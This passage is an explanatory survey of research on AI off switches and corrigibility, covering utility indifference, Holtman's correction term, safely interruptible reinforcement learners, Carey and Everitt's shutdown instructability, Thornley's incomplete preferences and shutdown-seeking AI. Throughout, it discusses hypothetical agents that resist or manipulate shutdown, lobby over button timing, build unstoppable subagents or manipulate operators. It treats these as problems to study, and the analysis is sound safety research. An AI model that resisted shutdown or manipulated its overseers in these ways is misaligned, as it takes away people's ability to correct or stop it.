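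Another commenter raised a more serious problem, that the AI will sometimes ignore a real shutdown signal if doing nothing is the default. The policy counterfactual is a bad off switch for the same reason. Armstrong confirmed that this was true of his proposal, which therefore can't guarantee Requirement 1, that the agent shut down on command. The proposal doesn't solve the preservation problem either, because, as Armstrong admitted, the AI has no particular incentive to keep the mechanism through which people choose, only to learn what they would have chosen.

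### How Holtman's agent protects its shutdown goal

Holtman claims to have solved the problem. He attributes part of the 2015 verdict to a "Platonic" model, in which the agent's utility function is outside the world and nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the function is part of the world, so the agent or something else can change it, and the agent uses its current function to judge any changed successor.

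When someone presses the button, Holtman's agent receives a single correction. This is the value of the current situation to an agent with the normal goal, minus its value to an agent with the shutdown goal. Suppose these values are 100 and 20. If the real agent's shutdown goal is intact, it scores

20 + (100 − 20) = 100.

If the agent has let something corrupt that goal, so that it will earn only 5 shutdown points, it scores

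5 + (100 − 20) = 85.

The formula still subtracts 20, because it uses an imagined agent whose shutdown goal is intact. The real agent therefore loses 15 by neglecting its shutdown goal, and Holtman proves that it has an incentive to protect that goal as long as there is some chance that the off switch will be pressed.

In his simulated car factory, the corrected agent didn't lobby to change the timing of the button press at any of the five levels of lobbying power he reports. At the highest level, a single lobbying action could have moved the press by five time steps.

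Damage to anything other than the goal still costs the agent nothing. If it lets equipment break, so that even an intact shutdown agent could earn only 5, its score is

5 + (100 − 5) = 100.

Holtman's simulations confirm this. In one, a process is going to stop the factory from making electric cars, the only kind worth making once the button is pressed. The agent could prevent this early on by giving up one car, but it doesn't, and the factory later stands idle. In another, the agent is indifferent between a second petrol-car line that stops on command and an equally expensive one that doesn't. His new model therefore protects the agent's own goal but leaves the problem of the building site unsolved.

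Holtman deals with that by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the normal goal, which applies whenever an agent with the shutdown goal could not earn at least 5. The agent then gives up the one car and builds the line that stops. The penalty applies both in the real future and in the imagined one without a press, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to change the time of the press. Holtman has resolved the conflict between Requirements 4 and 5 by altering U_N, which seems a reasonable compromise. But the agent still has no reason to prevent damage that lowers shutdown utility from 20 to 6.

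### What Holtman's proof assumes

The proof requires that the agent can keep its reward function intact. Holtman tests this with a magical cat that offers the agent petrol cars if it removes its own correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button press. If a penalty of 10,000 is added for changing the function, the cat must offer 5,000 more cars, since each is worth 2. But if the penalty is too high, the agent may build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, or give cars to anyone who threatens to tamper with its function.

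The proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which goal the agent has. Holtman found that without this condition, the agent would build a device that sabotages electric-car production if it detects the pure shutdown goal in the agent's core. The real agent always has the combined goal, so the device never goes off. But it does go off in the imagined future that the correction uses, where it might reduce the value of shutdown from 20 to 5. The real agent would then score 20 + (100 − 5) = 115 after a press, and it lobbies to collect this bonus sooner. Holtman removes the incentive by redesigning the calculation so that the imagined agent also has the combined goal in its core and the device has nothing to detect.

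Requirements 2 and 3, which forbid the agent from preventing or causing a press of its shutdown button, depend partly on engineering. In the simulation, the agent presses or disables the button if doing so raises car production by 1 per cent, so designers have to ensure that interference would reduce production. Holtman also reports that an agent can still lobby for other reasons while satisfying the five original requirements and a sixth he added about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown.

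Holtman's case for Requirement 4 is also incomplete. If the agent builds a subagent that makes only petrol engines, it has no specific reason to make that subagent stoppable, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars and doesn't penalise engines. Holtman expects that an advanced agent would usually want to be able to stop its subagents anyway, because its own plans might change, and he assumes this is enough. He also suggests replacing full shutdown with a goal of quickly accepting authorised changes to U_N, so that people could tell the agent to stop making engines. That would work only if the agent could still control the subagent, which is what Requirement 4 was supposed to ensure.

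## What later researchers kept and what they replaced

Holtman's agent, like the one in *Corrigibility*, starts with a model of its world that includes the off switch. A machine that learns by trial and error has no such model at first, and learns what it loses from an interruption only when someone interrupts it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong asked how to keep such a machine from learning to avoid interruptions. Armstrong was a MIRI research associate by June of that year, according to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

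### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to walk out, a trip is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

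The designers want the agent to keep fetching boxes as if nobody would interrupt it again. They have given it the right reward function, but the interruptions distort what it learns. Soares and colleagues instead worried that U_N might be wrong, and wanted a button for that case.

Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong's 2015 workshop paper with a first attempt at the problem, which gave the agent a compensating reward for a single interruption. (They list that paper as "Utility indifference", the title of the 2010 report.) Their own method uses no compensating reward and treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, a separate policy chooses the agent's actions, such as stepping back from a cliff, and the agent learns from them as if it had chosen them itself.

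What it learns then depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard ones, both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each estimating the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step they move Q(s, a) a little way towards a new estimate:

- in Q-learning, r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′;
- in Sarsa, r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

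Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the difference matters with an example that has two states, which we can picture as rooms. The agent can earn 0.9 a step by staying in the first room. It can also earn 1 for moving to the second room and 1 for each step there, but people sometimes interrupt it in the second room and force it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ at 0.5, staying put is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8 in all. Moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If the chance of an interruption is at least a half, moving is worth no more than

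1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75.

Sarsa learns this lower figure and keeps the agent in the first room, where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning arrives at 2 because it values a room by its best available action, whether or not the agent got to take it. The agent learns from each interruption only that the forced action earns nothing.

Q-learning alone would not have kept the warehouse robot fetching boxes. If the person who carries it inside counts as part of its environment, even its best action outdoors gets it soaked half the time, so Q-learning will also learn that trips outside aren't worthwhile. To prevent this, the interruption has to be recorded as the robot's own action. Sarsa then needs only a small change to update its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

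### What the proofs cover

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though it learns in a world that has them. They prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa meet this definition, on the usual assumptions that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

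The last assumption means the button can't work every time at first. If an interruption always stopped the agent in some state, the agent would never learn what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let it ignore some interruptions, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Armstrong's 2010 detonator also had to fail now and then, but that was so the AI could calculate what it would gain by surviving.

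Orseau and Armstrong's last theorem is about an ideal agent that nobody could build. They adapted it from an agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, and it learns to act well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. In the proof, the agent obeys an interruption at step t with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, it would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps, though the operator could try again at the next step. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the concern, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down.

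Arbital describes the ideal agent as a modified version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner, and says standard AIXI is interruptible too. But Orseau and Armstrong call AIXI a poor candidate for their kind of safe interruptibility because it may never learn to act optimally without extra exploration.

Arbital also objects to press reports that the two researchers had solved the general problem of off switches. As far as its writers knew, neither researcher had claimed this. The proofs assume an agent that doesn't examine or rewrite itself. The agent can't represent an interruption in advance, which Arbital calls a kind of blindness that a more general intelligence is unlikely to share. A real button has wires and an operator, and an agent that understands the world well enough to plan around other obstacles can plan around those. The theorem about the ideal agent avoids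 this problem by leaving interruptions out of the environment, so even an agent with unlimited computing power never models them. It is therefore a weak answer to Omohundro, whose argument was about agents that anticipate being switched off. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, a wiki page last edited in February 2017, still calls the paper "groundbreaking", but treats its subject as one part of corrigibility.

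Orseau and Armstrong end with a case their method doesn't handle. If operators interrupt a robot at 2 am every night, it ought to finish or secure its work beforehand. Under their method, the robot acts as if no interruption will come, so it has no reason to prepare. They suspect that scheduled interruptions need a completely different solution.

### Carey and Everitt's test of control

By 2023, there were several versions of indifference but no common standard for judging them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) supplied such a standard. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user does.

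Their model has the same three steps as the 2015 paper, but it separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the system, including any subagents, really shuts down. It also gives the human a utility function, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt then define three properties:

- The agent is obedient if an instruction to shut down always results in complete shutdown.
- It ensures vigilance if the human always gives that instruction when, on the information they have, they would expect to do worse by letting the agent continue.
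- It is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

An agent with all three is "shutdown instructable". The caution requirement is meant to exclude an agent that makes itself so indispensable that even a well-informed human would not dare switch it off.

Such an agent can't leave the human with an average utility below zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human says stop and the agent stops. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping is worth at least zero.

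By this standard, utility indifference achieves Armstrong's aim of removing the agent's incentive to control the instruction. Carey and Everitt prove that it also makes the agent instructable in a weaker sense, obeying in the situations that arise, but only under four conditions. When the agent pursues its normal goal, the human must remain vigilant and the agent must remain able to obey. Both instructions must always be possible, and shutdown must always be harmless. The first two conditions assume much of what a designer hoped the method would provide.

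They also examine "causal indifference", which they credit to Taylor (2016). It uses the same causal counterfactuals as Olah and Taylor's proposal, but adds the two utilities instead of weighting them by the actual probability that the button is pressed. Because the shutdown utility counts from the start, the agent won't build subagents it can't stop, as long as it has an obedient plan available. This answers the problem raised by Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper.

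Neither version protects the human's judgement. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an operator wants to shut the AI down half the time and says so accurately unless the AI manipulates them. Manipulation brings the AI some extra reward, however small, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then do exactly what the operator says. An operator who is manipulated out of requesting a shutdown they wanted loses 4 units of utility. The operator's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than having no AI running. The theorems in *Corrigibility* left this case open because they show only that the agent won't accept a loss to influence the button.

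Carey and Everitt's own algorithm has the agent maximise its reward subject to the three properties. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. A designer who could write that function down would have much less need of an off switch. Their definitions are probably more useful than the algorithm, because they can serve as a target for methods that work with less information.

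### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took the 2015 paper's result on fixed rewards further. His theorem, that an agent with even a slight preference about a press will act on it, rests on six conditions, which Thorstad sets out:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
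- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind how probability is divided between prospects that it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Suppose the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. Preventing a press makes the prospect it prefers more likely. This is an improvement by the third condition, and the agent has no scruples about doing it by the sixth, so it prevents the press.

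Thorstad's main objection is to the sixth condition. When he tells his dog to drop something it would otherwise prefer to eat, the dog drops it. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop, either because it cares about what people want or because it takes the request as evidence that something is about to go badly wrong. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train agents to be reliably averse to manipulating the button. Thorstad answers that nobody would need to train that specific aversion unless the agent were already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. The theorem holds given its assumptions, and the two disagree about how much respect for human wishes an advanced agent is likely to learn in training.

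A second theorem of Thornley's explains why exact indifference is so hard to maintain. It applies to agents with complete preferences, which roughly means that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, even a slight improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Such an agent might be indifferent between stopping tonight and running for weeks, but one extra chess win on either side would make it prefer that side. Armstrong's correction terms restore indifference after each change. Thornley instead proposes building an agent with incomplete preferences, which would not need these corrections.

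### No preference about when to stop

Thornley calls everything that happens to an agent from its start to its shutdown a trajectory. He wants the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines "no preference" behaviorally, as picking at random when given the choice.

Suppose the chess robot could stop tonight with 10 wins (A), run for several weeks and win 110 games (B), or run equally long and win 120 (B+). It prefers B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B or between A and B+. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to give B and B+ the same number as A, yet give B+ a higher number than B.

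An agent with such gaps in its preferences could be exploited. The robot might trade B+ for A, then A for B, and end up ten wins short. If it noticed this risk, it might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, so that it turns down B if it could have kept B+. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but it only has to be possible for an engineer to use it.

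An agent can seldom be certain when it will stop, so nearly every real option carries some chance of every length. Thornley argues that, with a few more conditions, his agent will choose between such options by maximising expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. In the original example, playing on gave the chess robot 10 wins if it stopped tonight and 110 if it didn't. Suppose that interfering with the switch makes a shutdown tonight very unlikely but still possible, and changes those figures to 8 and 108. Leaving the switch alone is then two wins better, whatever fixed weights the robot gives to the two lengths. At equal weights, the averages are 60 and 58. This gives the designer what indifference was meant to provide, without adding a correction term or subtracting the utility of shutdown.

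The coin from the 2015 paper could still make trouble. Suppose the figure for each length is an average over only the cases in which the agent stops at that point, and that the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to running on and 0.1 to stopping early. With heads worth 10 and tails 0, an agent that arranges to stop early only after tails would score

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,

instead of 5. Arbital's agent with a fixed weight for shutdown had the same weakness.

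### Training a neutral agent

Thornley and his co-authors have a way to train such agents. The agent plays the same small game many times and gets less reward for choosing a length it has chosen before. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose lengths at random.

Thorstad describes a 2026 test of this method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The researchers measure neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent reaches each possible game length equally often. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents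 scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad thinks the usefulness measure hides how much a neutral agent gives up. Suppose the agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button to lengthen the game and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 50.5 on average, yet it earns a perfect usefulness score because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. The loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness.

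The designers intended part of this loss. The button in the grid postpones the end of the game, much as disabling an off switch would, and an agent that passes up coins by not pressing it is doing what they asked. The objection is stronger when staying in operation is part of the job. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot of this kind would have no preference between recharging and stopping in the road.

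### An AI that wants to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson drop indifference altogether. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), they propose building AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its operators would control access to shutdown and grant it once the AI had done a useful task. An AI that became able to escape their control would use that ability to switch itself off, which would also warn them of how capable it had become.

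Soares and colleagues had considered an agent that wants to be shut down dangerous, because if it can't reach its shutdown button, it may do harm until somebody presses it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. Their success depends largely on whether the AI finds it easier to reach the button itself or to frighten the people who guard it. If operators make the button hard to reach so that the AI has to work for shutdown, they also make threats more attractive to it.

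To build an indifferent agent, the designer has to supply an accurate correction or preferences with the right gaps, and the agent still values its normal work. A shutdown-seeking agent needs only one simple goal, but it does useful work only as long as that work is its easiest route to being switched off.

### Whether indifference treats only a symptom

A commenter on Arbital's article about utility indifference questioned the reason for studying it. The commenter had understood corrigibility research to rest on an intuition that a well-designed AI would accept correction out of some kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knows how to model. Even if indifference works well, it doesn't make an AI humble, so the commenter saw it as treating "some of the symptoms of the underlying issue". The commenter thought it would be more natural to develop a proper treatment of an AI's uncertainty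 about what is right, or to have the AI adopt its users' own preferences about when it should shut down, and expected that both would probably work if researchers solved the rest of the control problem.

Arbital's article gives one reason to study indifference anyway. Switching between two goals is a small, exact case of letting evidence from people change what an AI values, and a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed with complicated values. The 2015 paper's example of an agent that wants to keep drugging people is also a partial answer, since it shows that the wrong kind of uncertainty doesn't produce humility.

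The best-known attempt to build in the right disposition is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve human preferences that it has to infer from what people do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an AI has an incentive to follow instructions if the human gives the best possible ones. Carey and Everitt show how it can fail when the human doesn't. In their example, the AI distorts an operator's report of what they want because it believes it can decode the distorted version. If its assumption about how the operator responds is wrong, the operator gets a utility of −2/3, compared with zero from shutting the AI down. An AI that left the operator alone and followed instructions would have given them 2/3 whether or not the assumption was right. The commenter may be right that indifference misses the underlying disposition, but cooperative inverse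 reinforcement learning also depends on what its designers got right beforehand.

### Whether the model is too narrow

In 2025, a LessWrong commenter also criticized MIRI's claim that its early work shows corrigibility to be hard. The commenter had read most of the public material and talked to Soares, and thought that the 2015 paper assumed a very specific kind of rational agent. They said that research advanced enough to support MIRI's claim would look more like 20 papers, each with a different setting and weaker assumptions, proving what is impossible and listing every way around the proof. They compared MIRI's inference to using a theoretical measure of a neural network's complexity to predict that such networks could never work.

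One defence of expected utility theory was that it is the best theory available, but someone objected that this doesn't make it informative about machines it may not fit. Others pointed to its successes in economics, and a sceptic answered that it also fails in many ways for every entity people apply it to.

A stronger reply is that an AI capable of inventing important new technology may come under pressure to remove inconsistencies that waste its resources, whatever its designers intended. This reply doesn't assume that today's systems are maximisers. The original commenter doubted that designers need an agent that nobody can exploit, and thought designers could train an agent not to complete its preferences. The commenter also called it an open empirical question whether an AI should repair its simpler inconsistencies.

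Thornley's work is close to what this critic asked for. He weakened the assumptions of the 2015 paper, found that the difficulty remained, and identified completeness as the assumption to give up. His results are evidence against the idea that the trouble comes only from assuming a utility function, but they also mean the 2015 paper's negative result doesn't extend to every kind of agent. Experiments with coins on a grid can't yet settle whether incomplete preferences would survive in a capable AI that learns and rewrites itself.
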